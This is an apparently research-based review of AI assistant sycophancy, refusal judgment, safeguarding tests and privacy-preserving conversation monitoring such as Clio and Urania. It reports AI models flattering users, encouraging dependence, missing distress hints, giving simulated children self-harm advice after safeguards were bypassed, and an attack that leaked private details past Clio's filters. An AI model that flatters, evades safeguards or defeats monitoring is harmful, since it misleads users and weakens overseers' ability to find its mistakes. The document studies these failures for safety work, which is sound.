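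According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's own automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. This audit uses a different measure, counting unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology. A model could score well on it and still give an answer that leaves out the person who has to clean up the park.

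Developers can train some of the flattery out. In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues retrained Llama-8B to prefer validating replies only where people had also validated the poster. On posts where the forum blamed the poster, the original model validated posters 58 percentage points more often than people did, and the retrained model did so 3 points less often than people. The retrained model also accepted the poster's framing somewhat less often, but a separate version trained specifically to challenge doubtful framing got no better at it. Instructing models to be less validating when appropriate worked badly, because they tended to apply the instruction to every message or to none.

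### What flattery does to the person in the quarrel

In the paper on prosocial intentions, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how people respond to feedback on a dispute, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

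People who got flattering replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person.

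The experiments don't show how much of this gap flattery caused. For the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the same title that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the critical one may have pushed people towards apologising as much as the flattering one pushed them away. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, since the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. The researchers also measured intentions, which participants reported straight after the chat.

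In one of the experiments, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from a person trusted it more, but the reply changed both groups' judgment and willingness to make amends by about the same amount. This suggests that a flattering friend would do as much damage as a flattering chatbot, and that chatbots are a problem mostly because they flatter so often. The result is also mildly encouraging, because criticism from a chatbot seems to influence people as much as criticism from a stranger.

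Users are unlikely to demand the critical version. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return, and many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Telling users about the flattery doesn't seem to help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people and showed some of them a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot was sycophantic. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

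Over time, flattery may also draw people away from those who would correct them, since a friend can't argue the other side of a quarrel they never hear about. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, while a control group had none. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that people given the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

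### Chatbots that set out to correct people

An assistant that flatters by default might still teach norms well if designed to. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this between August 2023 and April 2024 with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, which had from 464,000 to 37 million members. The researchers invited users to talk privately with a chatbot after moderators or an automated filter had removed one of their comments and a classifier had scored it as toxic. About 12% agreed, which gave 893 unpaid participants. The researchers randomly assigned them, in two waves, to a control group or one of five kinds of conversation.

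| Wave | Group | What followed after the user agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Control | No conversation |
| First | Default | The chatbot asked why the user had written the comment and tried to explain why it was inappropriate |
| First | Narrative | The same opening, but the chatbot made its case through stories |
| First | Normative | The same opening, but the chatbot appealed to the community's norms and had its rules to hand |
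| Second | Productive conversations | The chatbot asked what makes online conversations productive or unproductive |
| Second | Not proud | The chatbot asked about something the user had done online and was not proud of |

The researchers added the second wave because many people in the first had become defensive and found the chatbot condescending. With the gentler approach, hostility appeared in 11% of conversations, down from 29%, and some self-reflection in 34%, up from 12%. Several participants thanked the chatbot or asked how to behave better. The invitation had also changed, and fewer people accepted it, so the second wave may simply have attracted more receptive people.

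Behaviour did not measurably change. For four weeks before and after the removal, Foote and colleagues tracked how much participants posted and how toxic their comments were. They also recorded whether moderators removed further comments in the four weeks afterwards and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. No group differed significantly from its control group on any measure, nor did the chatbot groups combined. People who had reflective conversations did not improve more than people who had hostile ones.

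The study could have missed a small benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only around 100 people in the first wave and 165 in the second. The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old. Foote and colleagues also found that users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so the people who took the conversation well may have been those who rarely misbehaved and had little room to improve.

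Another of their explanations is that many participants already knew their comments broke the rules. Some said they didn't care or that the other person deserved it. A chatbot would add little by explaining the norm to such people. By contrast, the rules Matias posted on r/science reached newcomers before they wrote anything, when some probably didn't know what the board expected. A private chat also has no regulars to punish someone for breaking a rule they know.

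Moderation had already removed a comment by every participant, including those in the control groups. The experiment therefore measured what a private conversation adds to a community's correction. It did not test how such a conversation would affect someone whom no community has corrected, such as a person who discusses a quarrel only with an assistant.

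## The model's own judgment during a conversation

In-model judgment is the model's own choice of how to respond during a conversation. When two flatmates fall out, an assistant can reasonably talk to either of them, as long as it is honest. When the angry football fan asks for help finding the referee's house, the assistant may have good reason not to help at all. It can give him a method for finding the address, refuse, redirect him (for instance, to the league's complaints procedure) or, in some products, end the conversation.

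### How a model arrives at a reply

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text so far. That text includes hidden instructions from the provider, the conversation and, in some products, notes from earlier chats. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer. Whether the model helps or refuses depends on this text and on the tendencies it learned in training.

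Developers write down which tendencies they want a model to have. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is its constitution. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) summarizes the Model Spec as an attempt to give users as much help and freedom as possible while limiting harm through sensible defaults. That principle is too general to settle what the model should tell the football fan, so training has to fill in the detail. This training works like the training on people's preferences, except that the graders, who may be people or other models, judge sample replies against the written principles.

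OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or plans that would meaningfully help someone commit violence. It also wants them to discuss violence, without operational detail, with people who ask for historical, educational or preventive reasons. A student who asks why a bombing campaign failed should therefore get an answer that wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

The model has only the cues in the text to tell such people apart. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone but still belong to a worrying pattern, within one long conversation or across several. In April 2026 it said it had made ChatGPT better at recognising these patterns.

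### One reply for everyone who asks

Many people with different aims send an assistant the same message, and the model usually can't tell which of them it is talking to. Its reply is therefore, in effect, a policy for everyone who sends that message in that context. Anthropic's constitution advises Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly have sent a message and to look for the best overall response.

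Suppose 10,000 people ask a model how to find someone's home address from a name and a town. Nearly all of them want to return a wallet, deliver court papers or invite an old friend to a wedding, but 50 want to turn up at the home of someone who is afraid of them. The model could explain a full search method, suggest ways to make contact without learning the address, or refuse.

All the numbers here are invented. The full method is worth 1 point to an honest asker, and the partial answer is worth 0.7. Most of the 50 would find the address without help, but the full method would let 10 more of them find it, and the partial answer would let one more. Each victim found because of the reply counts as a loss of 1,000 points.

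| Reply | Benefit to 9,950 honest askers | Victims found because of it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search method | 9,950 | 10 | −50 |
| Ways to make contact without the address | 6,965 | 1 | 5,965 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial answer scores best by a wide margin here, but the best choice depends on *p*, the share of askers who mean harm. The full method is worth (1 − *p*) − 200*p* points per asker, and the partial answer is worth 0.7(1 − *p*) − 20*p*. The full method is best when fewer than about 1 asker in 600 means harm, and refusal is best when more than about 1 in 30 does.

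The result also depends on how bad it is for a victim to be found. Someone who rated that at 100 points instead of 1,000 would have the model give everyone the full method. At the other extreme, Anthropic's constitution says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one asker in a million would misuse the answer.

Cues let the model treat groups of askers differently. Suppose 20 of the 50 dangerous askers and 50 of the honest ones have recently raged to the assistant about the person they want to find. Of these 70 people, 29% mean harm, so the model should refuse all 70. Only about 1 in 330 of the other 9,930 means harm, so the partial answer remains best for them. Even with this fairly informative cue, most of the people the model refuses are harmless, and most of the dangerous askers still get the partial answer.

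A stated reason is a weaker cue than an outburst, because anyone can type it. If an assistant gave the full method for finding someone to everybody who claimed to be delivering court papers, people looking for a former partner would soon learn to make that claim. A librarian could ask to see the papers, but a model that can't check must either trust the claim or turn away people who are telling the truth.

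### OpenAI's changes of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT will say about violence, which would start rolling out within a few weeks. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), AI companies were facing growing scrutiny over young users and their role in detecting threats.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will say less about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. The limits on past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so a historian gets the same reply as someone who wants to imitate an attack. People can still ask how an attack affected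 a community or how to spot warning signs.

OpenAI will withhold these details even when other websites have them. As in the address example, a refusal prevents less harm when dangerous askers can easily look elsewhere. But an assistant that collects and arranges scattered facts about an attack saves an imitator work. The historian probably loses little more than some convenience.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that could be misused. If the football fan rants about the referee on Monday and opens a new chat about home security systems on Thursday, the Monday chat can affect Thursday's answer. OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

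For teenagers, OpenAI is restricting practical information about weapons and security systems even when nothing suggests violent intent. This policy uses age as a cue, although the model can't check age either. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company puts users in the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates they are under 18.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company describes the ending as automated, which could mean that either the model or a separate classifier decides.

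Ending a chat, like locking a forum thread, takes away a place where a user could rehearse a grievance for hours, in this case with a patient partner. But the user may have nobody else to talk to, whereas people shut out of a thread still have the rest of the forum. The user can also open a rival chatbot within a minute. Ending the chat also gives up any chance the assistant had of calming the user down.

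Some people who dwell on violence are not dangerous. A new father with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be terrified that he will hurt his baby and ask about it repeatedly, although he has no wish to do it. His messages could easily look like fixation on harming someone, and being cut off might seem to confirm his fear. When moderators lock a harmless thread, the people in it tell them, but OpenAI may be the only one able to count such mistakes in its chats. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company has promised a safety report every six months but has not committed to saying how many chats it ends.

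### Hints spread across an ordinary conversation

In the address example, the model recognised every outburst. Real models often miss cues, especially when people mention their troubles in passing. Peart and colleagues tested this with three community mental health support workers in London, who helped write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, at three levels of severity each.

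Every scenario used the same everyday conversation, in which a young person asks for help with things like answering a friend's message or making dinner from pasta and an egg. The researchers added five hints of trouble. In the mildest depression scenario, the user mentions sleeping badly, eating little, seeing less of other people, struggling to concentrate and lacking motivation. The user gave the hints either all together in the 21st message or one every five messages, ending with the 21st, so the model had always seen the same five hints by the time it wrote its 21st reply.

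Two of the support workers rated how strongly an assistant should respond. The scale ran from ignoring the distress, through sympathy and a gentle suggestion to seek support, to a firm instruction to get help, and then to dealing with the person's safety before the task. Spreading the hints out changed how most of the models responded, though it hardly changed the response the support workers wanted. The table shows how often each model's 21st reply was at least as strong as both support workers expected.

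| Model | Hints in one message | Hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

When the hints were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. It put the user's safety before the task in only one of 270 conversations, compared with 31% when the hints came together. Grok 4.3 did worse, failing to acknowledge the distress in 57% of conversations when the hints were spread out, compared with 1% when they came together.

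The scoring may make the models look worse than they were. It covered only the 21st reply, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor five messages earlier got no credit for it. The researchers also tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the hidden instructions, memory and classifiers that consumer apps add. A model that could reason before answering might have connected the hints more often.

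The scoring was also lenient in counting a reply stronger than the support workers wanted as a success, so an assistant that interrupted every task to ask about suicide would have scored 100%. The support workers may also have expected more than most users need, since the people they meet at work are already struggling. Serious trouble is much less common among all the people who tell a chatbot they slept badly. But a sentence suggesting support takes only a few seconds to read, so it can be worth including even if few of the people who see it need it. The assistant needs stronger evidence before pausing the task to discuss someone's safety.

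A Claude model graded all the replies and may have favored the two best performers, which are also Claude models. However, one of the researchers independently scored 80 replies and agreed closely with the grader, and the gap between 3% and 87% is too large for a slight bias to explain.

Peart and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Developers may have concentrated on acute crises, because a reply to an open statement of suicidal intent is easier to specify, test and defend than a reply to five stray remarks. The companies' written principles may also affect how their models respond. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests and to volunteer information they would want, while OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to override what the user has asked for. A model trained on OpenAI's rule might keep to the user's request and not address the hints. The study can't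 show whether the documents caused the difference between the companies' models, and both Claude models also responded more weakly when the hints were spread out.

### Tests with simulated children

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, published *Safety Not Found*, a test of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as children. The group seems to have changed its name from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which Sarah K (2026) still used that September in *We will not be silenced*, on the group's own website.

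*OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which 41% of ChatGPT's responses were judged harmful. ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm, drugs that induce vomiting and household items that can serve as poison. It also wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. The share of harmful responses rose to 82% when testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards.

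The goodbye letter is alarming however it is scored. The percentages are harder to interpret because Newsroom America, drawing on the group's own announcement, doesn't give the number of prompts, the version of ChatGPT, or the definition of a harmful response. Researchers write such prompts to find failures, so the 41% figure does not measure how often children's chats go wrong. The group also campaigns for tighter rules and says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

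In a similar test from August 2025, which Education Week (2025) attributes to an organisation with the same founder, 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful. Without evidence that the prompts and scoring stayed the same, the lower figure of 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT improved.

Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after OpenAI launched the teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. The testers rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some became worse in the new version.

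Explicit sexual roleplay is easy to recognise from the request itself, which may be why that protection held up. Safeguards are easier to get around when the right answer depends on who is asking and why. People often get around them by saying the question is for a story or a school project, which the model can't check.

### Whether good judgment carries over

Developers can't train a model on every conversation it will have, so it has to apply what it learned in training to cases nobody foresaw. Training can raise scores on one kind of test without achieving this. Peart and colleagues report that GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% in the company's own tests, where users stated their distress clearly. GPT-5.5, a later model, met the support workers' standard in 3% of the conversations where users gave scattered hints of distress. The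 two tests used different standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently do well when users state their distress and still do badly when they only hint at it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model might misbehave. Training on cases much like the test improved the models' scores on it, but they did no better in separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though helping with somebody else's problem was quite different from the test. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

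The results from Kutasov and colleagues may mean that models generalise better when they learn the reasons for good behaviour than when they only see examples of it. If so, a model that has learned why a sleepless and isolated person may need help should be better at noticing such a person in a conversation about pasta than one that has learned to react to the word "suicide". This is an extrapolation, because the study tested whether a model itself behaves badly, and noticing that a user is in trouble is a different skill.

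### Long chats and shared mistakes

Even a better-trained model can judge only from the text it has. A user can spread his questions across separate chats or two companies' assistants, so that no single chat shows the whole plan. Memory of earlier chats helps an assistant connect its own chats with the user, but it doesn't cover his chats with another company's assistant.

Seeing more of the conversation doesn't always improve a model's judgment. Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. They also cite an experiment in which researchers inserted statements, some of them suicidal, at different points in real therapy transcripts. The later a suicidal statement came, the less reliably models recognised it. One likely reason is that the model continues a text that includes its own earlier replies, so after 200 friendly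 messages about a man's secret discovery, another friendly message is the most likely to come next. Sycophancy would have the same effect. Peart's own conversations had only 21 messages from the user, so they can't show how much worse the problem gets in real ones, which can run to thousands of messages over several weeks.

A model also tends to make the same mistake with everyone. A forum's readers have different blind spots, so one may notice what the others miss, but an assistant is like a single reader who sees every thread. If it overlooks it when people mention that they have stopped eating, it will miss this in thousands of conversations on the same day, with no second reader to notice. Once somebody publishes a trick for getting around its safeguards, that may work for everyone too. However, a company that fixes such a mistake fixes it for all its users at once.

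### What the model does better than people

An audience can respond only after someone has posted, and moderators may take hours. A model can act sooner by leaving the search method out of its reply to the football fan, which may prevent the harm without anyone else having to intervene.

The model can also respond to far more people than human staff could. Peart and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each of them, OpenAI would need more than 5,600 full-time staff, and users would have to accept strangers reading these conversations.

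When a model relies on its own judgment during a conversation, a good reply can point the user towards help without anyone else finding out. This privacy may be part of the reason some users speak at all. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants spoke to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who thought they were dealing with a person.

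Mistaken suspicion also does less harm when it stays inside the conversation. If a model wrongly takes a tired student for a depressed one and suggests a counsellor, she can ignore the suggestion, whereas a mistaken police visit is much harder to undo. But if the model overlooks a student who is in danger, it won't detect its mistake, and its provider won't learn of it without some other way of looking at the conversations.

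## Monitoring many conversations without exposing individuals

Aggregate monitoring is meant to help a provider find its assistant's repeated mistakes without having staff read users' chats, which would seriously harm everyone's privacy. It reports patterns across many conversations while hiding individual ones, much as a census reports how many people in a town live alone without naming them.

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works and describes tests of it on real and invented chats.

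### From one chat to a group

If the woman who has stopped taking her pills had written to Claude and Clio had sampled her chat, Clio would have processed it in five steps.

1. A small Claude model reads the chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so her chat might become "The user asked whether stopping a medication could cause sleeplessness."
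2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups, often thousands of them.
3. A larger Claude model looks at 50 summaries from a group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a short title and a two-sentence description of what sets the group apart.
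4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The second condition stops one person with a hundred similar chats from forming a group alone.
5. A further Claude model scores each description from 1 (identifies one person or a few) to 5 (identifies nobody) and removes those that contain private information. A description that could fit a few thousand people scores 3, which is good enough to stay.

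An analyst sees the surviving titles and descriptions, arranged under broader headings. The woman might be one of 400 people in a group called "Advise on stopping psychiatric medication". The process costs an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

### Testing Clio

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 chats in 15 languages on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right one of 20 broad headings, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, covering topics like drug manufacture and dangerous home surgery, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of this drop to the test, because the model that generated the chats often wrote evasively about such topics and some of the headings overlapped. The 84% figure is still the more relevant one for detecting harm.

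Staff also read 200 real chats and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long chats on several topics left out some requests. This matters for the scattered hints that Peart and colleagues tested. If a young man asks how to cook pasta and mentions that he barely sleeps or sees anyone, a fair summary of his request is that he wanted a recipe. Clio would then group his chat with others about cooking, and nobody looking at the groups would learn that the assistant had missed the hints.

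To test Clio's privacy protections, the researchers ran it on 5,000 real chats and had a Claude model check for private details at each stage. The model found them in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The checker got 98% of 1,237 test examples right. This is good evidence that Clio seldom leaks private details by accident, but it doesn't show how well Clio would resist deliberate attempts to make it leak them.

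### The misuse and the classifier errors

Clio found a large group of chats in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and removed them. They also removed a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and some accounts that were reselling access to Claude. A model reviewing one conversation at a time would probably have missed the spam operation, and so would a forum reader who saw one post.

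Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each chat in a sample was, then compared the average rating in each group of chats with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked for errors where they didn't. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers with security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their monsters could do. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of chats in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Because the comparison uses Claude's ratings as the standard, it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

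For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy audit. Authorised staff can also link the results to individual accounts, which a human may then review. Clio was therefore less private when it caught the spammers than when it passed the privacy test. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees get no access to raw conversations, but this assurance covers the study of general usage.

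### Clio in 2026

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and it still works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies that three outside groups ran with it. The groups were from Stanford, Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people were handing over consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

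Anthropic warned these researchers not to take the groups at face value. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the descriptions tend to overstate harm, partly because the instructions call for plain descriptions of anything dangerous. Ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will report a problem in every one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

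Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The team could not identify anyone, though it linked one group to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that a determined attacker can sometimes get private medical details past Clio's protections. They tested a local copy of Clio with invented patients. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It regards such an attack on the real system as possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The researchers doubt that better filtering will be enough without a formal guarantee of privacy.

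### Differential privacy

The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. Its definition compares two collections of chats, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains a particular chat and the other doesn't. A method M for producing reports is differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results E,

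Pr(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets how much difference one chat may make. When ε is zero, the chat can make no difference, and larger values allow more. Delta (δ) is an extra allowance, usually tiny, for cases where the main limit fails.

Suppose that without the woman's chat, there is a 10% chance that a report will mention people who stop taking lithium. The table shows how high that chance could go if her chat is included, ignoring δ.

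| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible chance with her chat included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

With an epsilon of 0.04, differential privacy ensures that someone who reads the report learns almost nothing about whether a particular person was in the data. With an epsilon of 5, it guarantees very little privacy, although a real system may leak much less than the guarantee allows.

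A method achieves this by adding random noise. For a simple count, the noise needed averages roughly 1/epsilon, or about 25 chats when epsilon is 0.04. That hardly affects a count of 40,000 but makes a count of 10 meaningless.

Clio's protections depend on models following their instructions and on attackers not finding a workaround. If the method is implemented correctly, the differential privacy guarantee holds regardless of what an attacker already knows or whether the models follow their instructions. But it covers only what the provider publishes, and the provider still has the original chats.

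### Google's private summaries

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), built by researchers at Google, is a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It adds noise when grouping chats and again when counting the chats in each group, then drops groups whose noisy count is too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes each group's description. That model never receives the chats themselves, so it can't repeat a name from one.

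Liu and colleagues built a simplified version of Clio and measured how many of its topics Urania also found. Urania scored 0.723 out of 1 with the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 with the strictest, as the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. The missing topics were probably mostly small ones, and if so, a safety team would miss the unusual behaviour it most wanted to find.

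Even the strictest of these settings was fairly loose by the formula. Its allowances for each step add up to an epsilon of about 5, the value at which the woman's 10% could become 99%. For the weakest setting, the total is about 17.

Liu and colleagues asked a language model to compare both systems' descriptions with the original conversations, and it preferred the private system's descriptions in 62% to 70% of cases. But when the model scored each system's descriptions separately from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4. The preference is a modest achievement because neither system described individual conversations well.

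Google has since used Urania on Gemini. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images. Its statistics had a combined epsilon of at most 0.04, and no researcher looked at any image or individual prompt. That epsilon is far lower than the one in the earlier test. The two aren't directly comparable, but a large sample makes a low epsilon more practical, because noise that would swamp a group of 50 barely affects a group of 5,000. The study was about viral pictures, adverts and classroom diagrams, so it doesn't show how well Urania finds harm.

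Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, and many people have more than one about the same problem. If the woman had 40 chats about her pills, an epsilon of 0.04 for each could add up to 1.6, which would allow a finding to be about five times as likely as it would be without her chats. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's chats together as an open problem.

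### Harms too rare to form a group

Clio and Urania both hide small groups, which limits what their reports can show about rare harms. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice about stopping medication in 1 of every 100,000 chats. A sample of a million chats would contain about ten of these, too few to appear as their own group if the minimum group size is 50. The provider would need a sample of about five million to expect 50.

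With five million chats, the group would still fall short of 50 nearly half the time, because the number of harmful chats varies from sample to sample. A 95% chance of reaching 50 would take about 6.2 million. The calculation also assumes that every harmful chat ends up in the same group. If the algorithm split them evenly between "Advise on psychiatric medication" and "Discuss trouble sleeping", the provider would need about twice as many chats.

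Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, so their sample of 2.1 million would normally miss any use rarer than about 1 in 42,000. With the same minimum, the outside studies of Claude, which each covered 250,000 conversations, would have missed anything rarer than 1 in 5,000. Yet on a service as large as ChatGPT, a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 reaches thousands of people.

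Dropping the minimum, as Anthropic does in its safety runs, solves only part of the problem. The grouping algorithm assigns every chat to a group, so ten unusual chats may end up with 3,000 ordinary ones in a group whose title doesn't mention them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a harm is absent. A provider that already knows which harm it is looking for can do better by building a classifier for it and running that on every chat.

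### How often users show signs of crisis

OpenAI has used this more targeted approach to estimate how many people show signs of crisis in ChatGPT, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for three kinds of trouble.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
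| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

At a rate of 0.07%, 630,000 of 900 million users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. Such signs are also common enough for aggregate monitoring to detect. At a rate of 0.05%, about 500 messages in a sample of a million would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

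OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. Suppose 0.15% of users are in danger, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 0.22% of users in total. If a new version wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000, the total would fall to 0.17%, and users would seem to be doing better even though only the classifier had changed.

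The same announcement estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and about suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. This use of aggregate monitoring is different because it measures the assistant's behavior. It is probably more useful for guarding against a bad assistant, since a company can change its model more easily than the number of people in despair.

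### Scoring the replies instead of the users

A team at Microsoft has developed a way to monitor the assistant's side of conversations. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, start from the problem that nobody can tell from one message whether a chatbot is harming someone. An affectionate reply may be harmless to one user and feed another's dependence over several months. So their detectors ignore the question of harm and look for eight things an assistant might do:

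- claim to be conscious
- claim to have human experiences
- claim to have a body
- claim to have emotions
- encourage the user to stay for the assistant's own sake
- present itself as better than human company
- promise to agree with the user whatever happens
- help the user invade someone's privacy

The last would cover a reply that helps the football fan track down the referee.

To detect risky replies, a simple classifier picks out suspicious ones, and a language model then checks only those. On replies that a person had labelled, an average of 86% of the system's flags were right (precision), and it found an average of 76% of the cases (recall). The researchers had deliberately provoked many of these replies, so risky ones were far more common than in ordinary use, where precision would probably be lower.

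Akpinar and colleagues then tried the detectors on about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. Screening the replies first reduced the number of checks by the language model by 97.1%. The combined system flagged 1.5% of the replies, but that rate is hard to trust because the system is supposed to flag only what the language model confirms, and the language model alone flagged only 0.4%.

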